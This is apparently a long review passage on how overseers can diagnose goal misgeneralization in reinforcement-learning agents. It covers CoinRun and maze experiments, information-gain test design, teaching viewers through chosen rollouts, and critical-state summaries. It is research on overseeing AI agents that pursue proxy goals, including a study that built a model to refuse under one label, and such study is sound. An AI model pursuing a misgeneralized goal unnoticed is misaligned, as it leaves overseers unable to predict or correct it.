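The second equation, the adjustment formula, differs from the first only in how it weights the two floors. In the mazes the analyst watched, a pill on the left always came with the same floor, so conditioning gives that floor a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. The adjustment formula weights each floor by how common it is overall, which is about half for each.

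Suppose agent A ignores the pill completely. It goes left with probability 0.996 on one floor and 1 − 0.987 = 0.013 on the other. Conditioning gives 0.996. The adjustment formula gives 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.013, or about 0.50, which is close to the measured 0.536. (Déletang and colleagues' table and description disagree about which floor went with which side, but this doesn't affect the finding.)

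The adjustment formula can't replace the experiment here. It requires the probability that agent A goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is the "wrong" one. That combination never occurs in the mazes the analyst watched. More recordings of those mazes wouldn't provide the probability, so someone has to build a maze with that combination and put the agent in it.

### Measuring diagnostic value in advance

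A rollout multiplies the overseer's odds between two goals by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the rollout under one goal divided by its probability under the other. When the pill and the floor point in opposite directions, a pill-seeking agent might go to the pill with probability 0.99 and a floor-following agent with probability 0.01. If the agent goes to the pill, the ratio is 99, so a single rollout turns even odds into 99 to 1 in favour of pill-seeking. In a maze where the pill and the floor point the same way, both probabilities are 0.99 and the ratio is 1.

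An overseer can calculate this ratio only after seeing what the agent did, but has to choose the situation beforehand. The usual solution is to average over what the agent might do. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, a 2026 paper that uses this method to study how planners economize on thinking, traces it to work by Lindley in 1956. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) gives the standard formula for the quantity to maximize, the expected information gain. For an overseer it would read:

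EIG(x) = H[p(g)] − E_y[ H[p(g | x, y)] ]

Here x is the situation, g is the agent's goal and y is what the agent does. H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the overseer is certain and 1 when two goals are equally likely. The formula is the overseer's present uncertainty minus the uncertainty they should expect to have after seeing the rollout.

### Three goals in CoinRun

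Suppose an overseer of the CoinRun agent thinks three goals are equally likely: reach the coin, go right, and reach the end wall. The overseer's uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The table compares three ways to alter a training level. The last column assumes each prediction is 90% reliable, with errors split evenly among the other outcomes.

| Change | Reach the coin | Go right | Reach the wall | Gain if certain | Gain if 90% reliable |
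|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an obstacle | Runs to the coin at the end | Same | Same | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Move the coin | Takes the coin | Runs past it | Runs past it | 0.92 bits | 0.48 bits |
| Move the coin and let the agent pass through the end wall | Takes the coin | Goes through the wall | Stops at the wall | 1.58 bits | 1.02 bits |

If an obstacle that killed the agent were removed, the overseer would learn nothing about which of the three goals is correct, because all three predict the same run to the end of the level. A viewer might still well imagine this change after watching the agent die.

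If the coin is moved, the agent takes it with probability 1/3, leaving the overseer with no uncertainty about its goal. With probability 2/3 it runs past, leaving two equally likely goals and 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore 2/3 of a bit, down from 1.58 bits, for an expected gain of 1.58 − 0.67 = 0.92 bits (calculated before rounding). If the predictions are only 90% reliable, an agent that runs past the coin still has about a 5% chance of being a coin-seeker that failed to take it, and one that takes the coin has about an 18% chance of pursuing something else. The expected gain then falls to 0.48 bits.

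Repeating the moved-coin test would make up for unreliable predictions, but the total gain could never exceed 0.92 bits, because "go right" and "reach the wall" always predict the same behaviour. To distinguish these two goals, the overseer has to change the wall as well as moving the coin, as Langosco and colleagues did with their permeable wall. Changing only the wall would not help, because the coin would still lie in front of it and touching the coin ends the level, so an agent with any of the three goals would stop at the coin.

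### An agent that wants the coin but can't reach it

The calculation so far leaves out a fourth possibility, that the agent is pursuing the coin but lacks the skill to get it. This is a capability failure, which needs a different remedy from goal misgeneralization.

Suppose all four hypotheses are equally likely. Two of them say that the agent's goal is the coin, so the overseer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is. If the overseer puts the coin on a high ledge, only a skilled coin-seeker will collect it. An agent that misses it might be an unskilled coin-seeker, or it might be going right or heading for the wall, so there is still a one-in-three chance that it is pursuing the coin. The overseer's expected gain is 0.31 bits. If the overseer instead puts the coin on flat ground, a few easy steps from the agent's route, both kinds of coin-seeker will collect it. An agent that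 ignores it isn't pursuing the coin, so the overseer gains the full bit.

The coin must also be far enough from the agent's path that the agent won't touch it by accident. In a maze experiment, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that an agent heading for a visible object stepped on an invisible one about 20% of the time. If a CoinRun agent touched a coin by accident that often, the gain from moving the coin in the three-goal example would fall from 0.48 bits to 0.35.

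In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of easy tests to Atari games. They reasoned that a drop in score on a harder version of a game could just reflect the difficulty, so they mostly made the games easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a motorway, all the cars stand still. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and earlier research had found that agents learn to watch that paddle. Blüml and colleagues froze it whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, which should make no difference to a player who watches the ball.

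Every type of agent tested scored significantly lower across the altered games as a whole, although one type still averaged above expert human level. People adapted far better in a study with 128 participants. These results rule out the explanation that the altered games were too hard in the ordinary sense. But a game that is easy for a person may still be unfamiliar to a neural network, and an agent can play badly in an unfamiliar scene without pursuing a different goal. The CoinRun result is better evidence of a wrong goal, because the agent kept dodging and jumping skilfully while it ignored the coin.

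Researchers can control for skill more tightly in language models. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) gave a small model the same multiple-choice questions under one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They first taught the model a mixture of two behaviours, each of which answered under one label and refused under the other. They then rewarded correct answers under label A only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under A and fell from 40% to zero under B, because the model now refused. It still had the skill to answer, since it answered the same questions under A. Because the researchers had built in the refusals, the experiment shows how to rule out lack of skill, but not how often such failures arise naturally. Edits to ordinary prompts also rarely isolate one factor this well, since they can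 have side effects.

### Goals nobody has listed

The main objection to choosing situations this way is that the calculation covers only the goals someone has thought of. Suppose an overseer lists only "reach the coin" and "go right", but the agent's real goal is to reach the end wall. The overseer moves the coin, and the agent runs past it. After applying Bayes' rule, the overseer is certain of the wrong goal, "go right", even though the test was ideal by the overseer's own calculation because it removed the whole bit of uncertainty.

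This assumption is standard in research on goal recognition. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025), for example, defines the problem as starting from an exhaustive and mutually exclusive set of possible goals. That is reasonable for a delivery robot with six possible destinations, but a trained network might follow any regularity in its training data, including ones that people don't notice.

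In simple worlds, a researcher can list every possible goal. Langosco and colleagues counted every accessible square of their small grid world as a possible goal, and Amin and Singh allowed any assignment of rewards to states. But the list is only as complete as the description of the states. If an object is described only as "yellow", the list can't include a goal that depends on something more specific than being yellow, which is roughly what happened in the best-studied case.

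### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent usually chose the gem, suggesting that it followed colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined this behaviour by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and testing them over more than 10 million episodes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first removed some possible confounds. The original program shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent might therefore have chosen the gem partly because the gem was visible more often. They redrew the objects in pure colours so that both stayed visible. They also removed dead ends from the mazes so that an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other.

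They then trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. Neither "follows colour" nor "follows shape" predicts this change, because both lines have the same shape as the training goal and a different colour.

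This behaviour arises because the agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and has no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect a yellow gem or a green line, but not a pure red line. It therefore goes to a yellow gem over a red line, and looks as if its goal is to reach yellow objects.

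To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained new agents against plain black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. Roughly equal numbers of agents favoured each line, and many had no strong preference. This fits the idea that the choice of channel is arbitrary. An agent's choice between the two lines also accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

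Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute only part of the behaviour to the colour channels. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have been following shape as well. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. They also warn that an explanation of one trained agent may not hold for another trained in the same way with a different seed.

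In more recent work by Brown and Young, shape generally influenced agents more than colour did, but the strength of the effect varied within each category. Crosses were the most influential feature and black the least. Training on one feature also sometimes changed how agents responded to another. An overseer who lists "colour" as a single hypothesis may therefore be grouping together several that make different predictions.

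The maze case suggests a partial defence. When a rollout is improbable under every listed goal, the overseer should suspect that the agent's real goal is missing from the list. The switch to the green line could have prompted that suspicion. But this check fails when a wrong goal on the list happens to predict the agent's behaviour, as "go right" does for an agent that is really heading for the wall.

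Another defence is to keep revising the list of candidate goals. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to help investigate unknown physical processes. The system can add or drop candidate models between experiments, and it picks each experiment to discriminate among the current candidates. An overseer could do the same with goals, though the system wasn't designed for that, and someone or something would still have to propose the right one.

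### Searching automatically

In CoinRun it is easy to think of moving the coin, but most environments can be altered in far more ways than a person could consider. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) describes the design of environments that amplify differences in agents' behaviour as under-explored. According to *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), Gall, Ruml and Keren studied a related problem in 2021, which was how an observer could modify an environment so that an agent reveals its goal earlier.

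*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automated the calculation of expected information gain to learn what people want from a robot. The program keeps a probability distribution over how much a person cares about features such as path length and terrain. It samples several possible sets of preferences, works out the best route for each, and finds the pair of routes whose comparison would be most informative. It repeats this in different environments, for example with grass in place of gravel, and keeps the most informative environment. The person then picks the better of the two routes, and the program updates the distribution.

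Twenty-five participants each answered six such questions per task. On a tabletop task, the preferences the program learned had a median correlation of 0.97 with the correct ones, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods, although the difference from the better of these was not statistically significant. On a navigation task, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. Participants also found the program's comparisons easier, rating them 6 out of 7, against 4.5 and 5 for the other methods. This is mildly encouraging, because the most informative situations might have been the hardest to understand. However, the participants had an easier job than an overseer does, since the researchers had told them which preference to express.

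To diagnose an agent, a designer could keep the search but replace the person's answer with the agent's behaviour. The program would then look for environments in which different goals lead to different routes. It would still cover only goals made up of features the designer listed.

The regret-based training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied avoids this limitation because its adversary searches for the levels with the most regret, which doesn't require knowing which proxy the agent is following. In most of their experiments, the adversary picked distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the underlying mix. One version also edits levels, and it could prevent misgeneralization even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, as long as the edits could create them.

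An overseer could use such an adversary to find revealing situations for an agent that has finished training. This would require a reliable measure of the intended reward in those situations and a good estimate of the best possible score. In the task with keys and chests, poor estimates misdirected the most flexible adversary. The agent can also score poorly because it lacks skill, so the overseer would have to check each level for that possibility. A level on which the agent does badly shows that something is wrong, but doesn't identify the agent's goal.

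Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, take their hypotheses from the agent's successes. Their system, AGNI, examines successful runs by AI agents that work through the command line. It uses a language model to list the assumptions each run relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, then changes the environment so that one of them fails. It keeps the new version only if the original solution no longer works, an adapted solution does, and a capable agent succeeds at least once. The equivalent in CoinRun would be to notice that the coin was at the right-hand end in every successful run, and to move it somewhere else the agent could still reach.

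Across seven models, the average success rate on one set of tasks fell from 84.1% to 53.4% after these changes. Singh and colleagues were measuring how well agents adapt, and much of the drop seems to be capability failure. Telling the agents what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss, and weaker agents often repeated a failed approach and then gave up. To find a wrong goal, an overseer would need to pick out the runs in which the agent competently did something else. The method could help overseers find hypotheses they would have missed, but it relies on a language model to identify the assumptions, and any it doesn't identify will go untested.

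## The case for choosing rollouts by what the overseer already believes

Two overseers can watch the same rollout and learn very different amounts from it. Suppose one is 95% sure that the CoinRun agent is pursuing the coin, the other is 95% sure that it is trying to go right, and neither considers a third goal. Both watch the agent run past a coin that has been moved. The first has to abandon a firm belief, while the second learns almost nothing. A standard measure of surprise, −log₂ of the probability a person gave to what happened, is 4.3 bits for the first overseer and 0.07 bits for the second.

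Expected information gain doesn't reflect this difference. It is 0.29 bits for both overseers when calculated from their own beliefs before the rollout, because it weights each outcome by how likely the overseer thinks it is. An overseer who is confidently wrong therefore expects to learn little. Someone who had already run the agent and knew what each overseer believed could tell that only one of them needs to see this rollout.

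On this view, a person learns more from a rollout the further it departs from what they expected, so a selection rule should start from a model of their beliefs. This fits Miller's point that an explanation should address the alternative the listener has in mind, but here that alternative comes from the listener's beliefs about the agent rather than from how people generally imagine alternatives. Most of the research comes from robotics and aims to teach people how a robot will behave, so using it to diagnose goal misgeneralization is an extension.

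### Do viewers infer rewards?

To predict what someone will learn from a rollout, a program needs a model of how people learn from rollouts. The usual choice is inverse reinforcement learning with the roles reversed. The person infers the machine's reward function, rather than the machine inferring the person's, and then predicts the machine's behaviour in a new situation by working out what would earn the most reward.

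Given such a model, choosing the rollouts becomes a problem in machine teaching, the search for the smallest set of examples that will lead a particular kind of learner to a known answer. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found that people demonstrate a task differently when teaching it than when simply doing it, and that even standard inverse reinforcement learning programs benefit from demonstrations meant to teach. A trained agent only does its task, so someone else has to choose the runs that would teach the overseer.

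*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach with a simulated self-driving car. Participants watched the car in a few traffic situations, then picked its path from four options in new ones. In the simplest model, a viewer rules out every reward function for which the path shown isn't perfectly optimal. A single rollout was enough for that viewer, because every other candidate reward would have produced at least a slightly different path. Real viewers can't see such slight differences, and they did poorly after that one rollout. They did significantly better with rollouts chosen for a less exact viewer, who rules out a reward only if its best path would look clearly different from the one shown.

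Even then, they did not do significantly better than people who had watched eight randomly chosen drives. Huang and colleagues traced part of the problem to one-sided examples. In some situations the car could either speed up and merge in front of another car or slow down and merge behind it. When one of these strategies was correct, people who had seen only the other did worse than people who had seen neither. They seemed to assume the car always did what they had seen it do. When the program also had to show every such strategy at least once, people who watched the drives it chose did better than the random group, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

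Runs from CoinRun's training levels are one-sided in the same way, since the agent always ends up at the coin. If the finding carries over, an overseer who has watched many of them may be worse at predicting what the agent does when the coin is moved than someone who has watched none. Frost and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their viewers scored far below chance after seeing only successes.

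But people don't always infer rewards. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, showed 147 people a summary of an agent's behaviour, asked them to predict its actions in new states, and asked how they decided. In a disguised medical task, 78% described matching each new case to similar cases in the summary, and only one person described inferring what the agent was trying to achieve. In a grid world, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described matching, while the other answers were too vague to classify.

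The difference affected how well people could predict actions from the summaries. In the medical task, people predicted 45% of actions correctly from a summary designed for matching and 33% from one designed for reward inference. Guessing would give 25%. In the grid world, the two kinds of summary did equally well, but people who described inferring a goal scored 66%, compared with 27% for those who described matching.

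*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) found more reward inference. Of 25 people who explained their predictions about two simulated robots, 15 wrote mostly about rewards and costs, and they generally predicted best. Only two relied mainly on copying what they had seen. Both studies used simple tasks and small groups of each type, and skilled predictors may just be more likely to think about rewards. Still, a program that assumes everyone infers rewards will be wrong about some viewers. An overseer who predicts by matching what they have seen could watch the agent run past one moved coin and conclude only that it ignores coins in similar-looking levels.

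### A delivery robot and some mud

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons describe a robot that carries a package across a grid. Its reward is a weighted sum of three features:

R = −3 × (patches of mud crossed) + 3.5 × (recharges) − 1 × (steps taken)

The viewer knows the features but not the weights, and has to infer them from rollouts. Each rollout rules out some weights. If the robot took one path when another was available, the path it took must have been worth at least as much to it:

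w · (f_taken − f_alternative) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and each f is the sum of the features along a path. The weights that satisfy all such conditions form the rollout's behaviour equivalence class, the set of reward functions under which the rollout would be optimal. A rollout is more informative when this class is smaller.

Suppose the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. The extra steps carry a penalty of 2 and the mud would have carried a penalty of 3, so the detour is the right choice. A viewer who compares it with the direct path can infer that the penalty for crossing mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. But the viewer doesn't yet know how much larger it could be, and might expect the robot to take much longer detours to avoid mud.

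The next rollout has two patches of mud and a possible detour of four extra steps. A viewer who thinks mud is terrible would expect the detour, but the robot goes straight. This is optimal if the straight path crosses only one patch, because the penalty is then 3 for the mud and 4 for the detour. If the path crossed both, the mud penalty would be 6 and the robot should take the detour. The viewer can now infer that the penalty for a patch of mud is at most that of four steps. From the rollouts together, the viewer can place the penalty between two and four steps, and the true figure is three.

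To measure how informative each rollout is, Lee, Admoni and Simmons scale the weight vector w to length 1, which doesn't change the robot's behaviour. With three features, the possible weights form the surface of a sphere, and each rollout rules out part of that surface.

The mud example doesn't involve the recharging station, so a circle is enough to show the calculation. For a viewer who knows only that steps reduce the reward, half the circle, or 180 degrees, is still possible. The two-step detour narrows this range to about 27 degrees, a factor of 6.8, and the straight path through the mud then narrows it to about 13 degrees, a further factor of 2.1. Showing the two-step detour again would leave the range unchanged, a factor of 1.

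All this depends on which alternatives the program compares with the robot's path. Standard inverse reinforcement learning generates them by changing one action at a time and then letting the robot continue optimally. This can produce a route that avoids mud at first and goes through it later, which isn't optimal under any set of weights and which no viewer would expect. It can also leave out a long detour that the viewer had in mind. The program may therefore overrate some rollouts and underrate others.

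Lee, Admoni and Simmons generate the alternatives from the viewer's possible beliefs instead:

1. Sample several sets of weights from the region that the viewer hasn't yet ruled out.
2. For every available rollout, work out the path that a viewer holding each set of weights would expect, and compare it with the path the robot takes.
3. Show the rollout that would shrink the region by the largest factor.
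4. Remove the weights it rules out, sample again from what remains, and repeat until no rollout would teach anything new.

In the second round, some of the sampled weights will penalize mud heavily. Under those weights, the agent would take the four-step detour, so the program calculates that the straight path would contradict them.

### Did viewers predict the robot better?

Lee, Admoni and Simmons recruited 216 people online and analysed the results of 212. Besides the delivery game, they used two others, one in which two kinds of tile carried different penalties and one in which steps carried a smaller penalty on a skateboard or a marked path. They disguised the objects as coloured shapes and told participants which features affected the reward. After watching five or seven rollouts per game, participants drew the path they expected the robot to take in six new layouts.

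The researchers ranked the layouts from easy, where nearly any weights a viewer might plausibly believe in would lead to the right path, to hard, where most would lead to a wrong one. Participants got 86% of the easy layouts right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, so the program predicted well where people would go wrong.

It was less good at correcting them. Compared with rollouts chosen by single-action changes, rollouts chosen by the viewer's likely beliefs lowered accuracy on easy layouts from 90% to 83% and raised it on hard ones from 37% to 44%. Overall, they had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants also rated them as more mentally demanding and rewatched them slightly more often.

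Half of the participants in each condition saw rollouts that introduced the features gradually, starting with two at a time. Splitting the results this way shows where the losses occurred:

| Alternatives came from | Features introduced gradually | Easy layouts | Hard layouts | All layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-action changes | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Single-action changes | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
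| Viewer's likely beliefs | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Viewer's likely beliefs | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

The loss on easy layouts occurred in the group that saw belief-based rollouts without a gradual introduction. Lee, Admoni and Simmons suggest that the first few rollouts may have differed too much from what people expected. By the program's measure, the rollouts eventually ruled out the same amount in all four groups. An ideal learner would therefore have done equally well in any group, but people need to make sense of one surprising rollout before they can learn from the next.

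The hard layouts matter most to an overseer. Predicting what the CoinRun agent will do when the coin moves is hard for someone who has only watched training levels, because most of what they believe about the agent leads to the wrong answer. But the improvement on hard layouts was only seven percentage points and barely significant (p = 0.048), and participants still got more than half of them wrong.

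### Checking what the viewer has learned

The 2022 program never checked whether viewers had learned what it assumed they had. If someone misunderstood the first rollout, the program chose every later one based on a wrong model of that person's beliefs. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests of viewers' understanding to correct this.

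Their program represents the viewer's beliefs with a particle filter, a collection of guesses at the weights, each scored by how plausible it is that the viewer holds it. After a rollout, guesses that agree with it keep their scores, and the others' scores fall in proportion to how badly they disagree. No score drops to zero straight away, so the program can recover if the viewer turns out not to have learned from the rollout.

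After each short lesson, the program asks the viewer to draw the robot's path in a new layout. A wrong answer is evidence about which weights the viewer believes the robot has. For instance, a viewer who sends the robot through mud it would have avoided must think the penalty for mud is smaller than it is. The program updates its estimate of the viewer's beliefs, shows the correct path beside the viewer's answer, and plays another rollout chosen to correct that mistake. It then keeps testing until the viewer gets that point right.

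The researchers analysed data from 204 people in three equal groups. One group only watched rollouts. Another also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answers. The third received the full program, including the extra rollouts and repeat tests. The median number of rollouts and tests was the same for every group. At the end, everyone predicted the robot's path in new layouts, and the researchers scored each path by its regret, or lost reward.

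Average regret was 0.42 for people who only watched, 0.29 for people who took tests and saw the answers, and 0.24 for people who had the full program. The difference between watching and the full program was significant, and came mainly from the harder of the two games. The group that took tests and saw the answers didn't differ significantly from either of the others. All three groups felt they understood the robot about equally well, even though the full program improved people's predictions.

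These results support testing viewers and responding to their mistakes, but they don't isolate the value of modelling beliefs, because no group received the tests and extra rollouts without the belief model. The group that only made predictions and saw the correct answers showed more than two-thirds of the average improvement, although the study is too small to show how much of that was chance.

### Scoring single actions

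A Bayesian method from 2025 judges actions by how far they exceed the viewer's expectations. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein present it in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), a volume of workshop papers. They score an action a in a state s by

P(a | s, R*) / average of P(a | s, Rᵢ)

where R* is the agent's true reward and the Rᵢ are samples of what the viewer might believe it to be. The true reward makes some actions more likely than the viewer expects, and those score above 1. Suppose the CoinRun agent keeps running past a nearby coin with probability 0.95, and the viewer's beliefs put that probability at 0.10. The action scores 9.5. In a training level, where the viewer expects the agent to keep running anyway, the score is close to 1.

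Under Bayes' rule, the score is also the factor by which the action should multiply the viewer's belief in the true reward. The method looks for a sequence of actions with a high total score, so it can include an early action from which the viewer learns little if it leads to a state where the viewer learns a lot from the next one.

Choudhury and colleagues found that their examples brought a simulated viewer closer to the true reward in a small grid world with three goals, but they haven't yet tested the method on people. For diagnosis, the method would also need a safeguard to ensure that the overseer sees what the agent actually does. The score can be high for an action the agent would hardly ever take, as long as the viewer thinks it even less likely.

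### Nobody knows the true reward

These methods were built for teachers who know the agent's reward function, but when overseers suspect goal misgeneralization, nobody knows the agent's goal. The programs for the delivery robot compute its paths from known weights. Huang and colleagues' program searches for rollouts that will raise the viewer's belief in a known reward function, and the Bayesian score has the true reward in its numerator.

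Assuming that the agent has the intended goal could seriously mislead the overseer. If a program took the coin to be the CoinRun agent's goal and picked real rollouts to convey that goal, it would favour those in which the agent happened to touch the coin, which are especially likely to mislead the overseer about what the agent is pursuing.

One response is to replace the single true reward with a probability distribution over possible rewards. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers such a distribution for language models, covering the reward functions that could explain a model's responses, and uses its width to measure the remaining uncertainty. A program could use this kind of distribution to show the overseer rollouts that conflict with the overseer's beliefs but fit most of the likely rewards. However, the distribution can only be as informative as the behaviour it is inferred from. If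 that behaviour came only from training levels, the distribution would still be split between "get the coin" and "move right", and the program would have no basis for teaching the overseer either one.

Another response is to test instead of teach. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) start from the person's own reward function, which the person may well know, and build a short exam for an agent whose reward function is unknown. They compare it to a driving test. In theory, if the tester can construct any environment and observe everything the agent would do in it, two environments are enough to check whether the agent's behaviour will be close to optimal for the person in every environment with the same states. Learning the agent's full reward function with Amin and Singh's method takes more environments.

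The exam is short because it only checks whether the agent has the right goal, without identifying a wrong one. An agent that ignores the moved coin fails, but the overseer still doesn't know whether its goal is to move right or to reach the wall. The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally for some reward, so the exam can't distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Brown and colleagues note that a tester who can only watch a trained agent can't be certain, since the agent might act differently the next time it reaches the same state.

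A better response is to check which steps need the true reward. The delivery robot example uses the known weights to compute the robot's path, but an overseer with a trained agent can get the path by running the agent. Neither comparing that path with the one a viewer expects nor working out which beliefs it contradicts requires knowing the agent's goal. The Bayesian score could likewise use the agent's action probabilities instead of those implied by R*. Without the true reward, the program could no longer confirm that the viewer has reached the right answer, but it could still detect when the viewer is wrong.

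A list of features is harder to do without. Lee, Admoni and Simmons told their participants which features carried rewards, and Huang and colleagues' model assumes that viewers know them. An overseer who is told that only the coin, the enemies and the number of steps can matter could weigh those three perfectly and never consider the wall. Viewers can also consider features that aren't on the list. In Lage and colleagues' grid world, some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though the researchers had told them that its behaviour depended only on the colour of the tiles. A program that models beliefs as weights on a fixed list can't represent that mistake, so it won't choose a rollout to correct it.

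### Asking the overseer to predict

Asking overseers to predict what the agent will do removes much of the need to model their beliefs. A designer would assemble a set of altered situations, ask the overseer to predict the agent's behaviour in each, and run the agent in all of them. The overseer would then see the rollouts that differed from their predictions, each beside the original run and the prediction. This method doesn't require knowing the agent's goal, and it works whether overseers predict by matching cases or by inferring rewards.

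Suppose an overseer has watched the CoinRun agent collect the coin in twenty training levels. The overseer correctly predicts that the agent will run to the coin at the far end when one obstacle is removed, but wrongly predicts that it will go to the coin when the coin is moved to open ground near the start. The program shows the overseer only the second rollout.

The best evidence for this comes from the 2024 group that made predictions and saw the correct answers, but its improvement over simply watching wasn't statistically significant. That group was also learning about a robot with a known reward and a short list of features. Overseers may also not welcome the method. In pilot tests for a study that taught people with deliberately wrong examples, Narayan noticed that participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If overseers share that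 tendency, they would give higher ratings to the rollouts they learn least from.

A prediction can also fail because the agent lacks skill rather than because of its goal, so the designer still has to choose situations the agent can handle.

Correct predictions are easier to misread. An overseer who believes the agent is heading for the end wall and one who believes it is going right will both correctly predict that it runs past a moved coin. The program would have nothing to correct, and both overseers would become more confident. Only a level with a permeable end wall would make one of them predict wrongly, but no one's predictions can show that this level is needed until it is already in the set.

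## The case for letting the agent's own behaviour pick the situations

Someone had to think of the permeable wall before any overseer could learn from it. Designers who compare rival goals, or who model what an overseer believes, can rank the situations they have thought of, but they can't deliberately test for a goal that nobody has considered. They could instead run the agent and use its behaviour, or the numbers its network computes as it acts, to choose which situations to show.

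Some methods of this kind replay moments from ordinary runs when the agent's choice of action mattered a lot. Others put the agent in an unfamiliar situation and let it continue from there, or find where its behaviour diverges from another agent's. Researchers developed most of these methods to help people judge how well an agent performs, so using them to find out what goal it pursues again extends them beyond their original purpose.

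### Moments when the choice of action matters

Most of a long run is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed condensing it much as sports scouts condense a player's matches into a short video. Their method uses Q-values, which many agents compute as they act. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent's network predicts if the agent takes that action now. HIGHLIGHTS scores each situation, or state, s by the gap between the best and worst actions a:

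I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The moment when a car approaches its motorway exit gets a high score, because missing the exit means a long detour. A moment on an empty stretch of road gets a low score, because small changes of speed make little difference there. The program keeps the highest-scoring states from many simulated runs and plays a short clip around each. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, so that near-identical moments don't fill the summary.

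Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, offered two similar tests. A state is critical if

H[π(· | s)] < t  or  max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where π(· | s) is the agent's probability of taking each action, H is entropy and t is a threshold, set separately for each test. The first test picks out moments when the agent is nearly certain what to do. With five actions available, an agent that takes one of them 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.32 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for choosing at random. The second test measures how much reward the agent would expect to lose by acting at random. The entropy test is useful only if the agent is uncertain when its choice hardly matters, so Huang and colleagues used a training method that rewards randomness. An agent that was always certain would make every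 state critical.

A hypothetical example from the same paper shows how this could expose a proxy that nobody had listed. A self-driving car's critical states include stopping at an empty pedestrian crossing, but not stopping for a person who crosses the road elsewhere. A viewer could guess that the car has learned to stop for crossings rather than for people. The example works because empty crossings occur in ordinary driving.

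Experiments suggest that such clips help people judge skill. Amir and Amir had 40 people compare Ms. Pacman agents trained with the same reward for different numbers of games, from 200 to 2,000. The odds of picking the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were about five times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips. People's confidence didn't reliably track their accuracy in either experiment.

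Huang and colleagues showed 60 people two driving agents that crashed about equally often, although the less trained agent failed in a few simple traffic situations. People who saw ten critical states from each agent were significantly more willing to take control from the less trained agent. People who saw a minute of driving or randomly chosen states were not. But the critical states also made people less willing to take control from either agent, which could be dangerous if an agent's goal is wrong.

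Huber, Weitz and colleagues provide the best evidence about goals in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They trained one Ms. Pacman agent on the normal score, one only on eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. For each agent, 133 people chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips answered significantly better than those who saw typical moments. However, these agents had different rewards and were playing the game they had trained on, so their goals could show in ordinary play, whereas a misgeneralized goal would not.

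HIGHLIGHTS is still in use as a standard of comparison, for example in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

### Relying on the agent's own estimates

These methods select important states using the agent's own learned estimates. Amir and Amir acknowledged that a poor agent might not recognize the states people would consider important. With goal misgeneralization, the estimates could be quite accurate but relate to the wrong goal.

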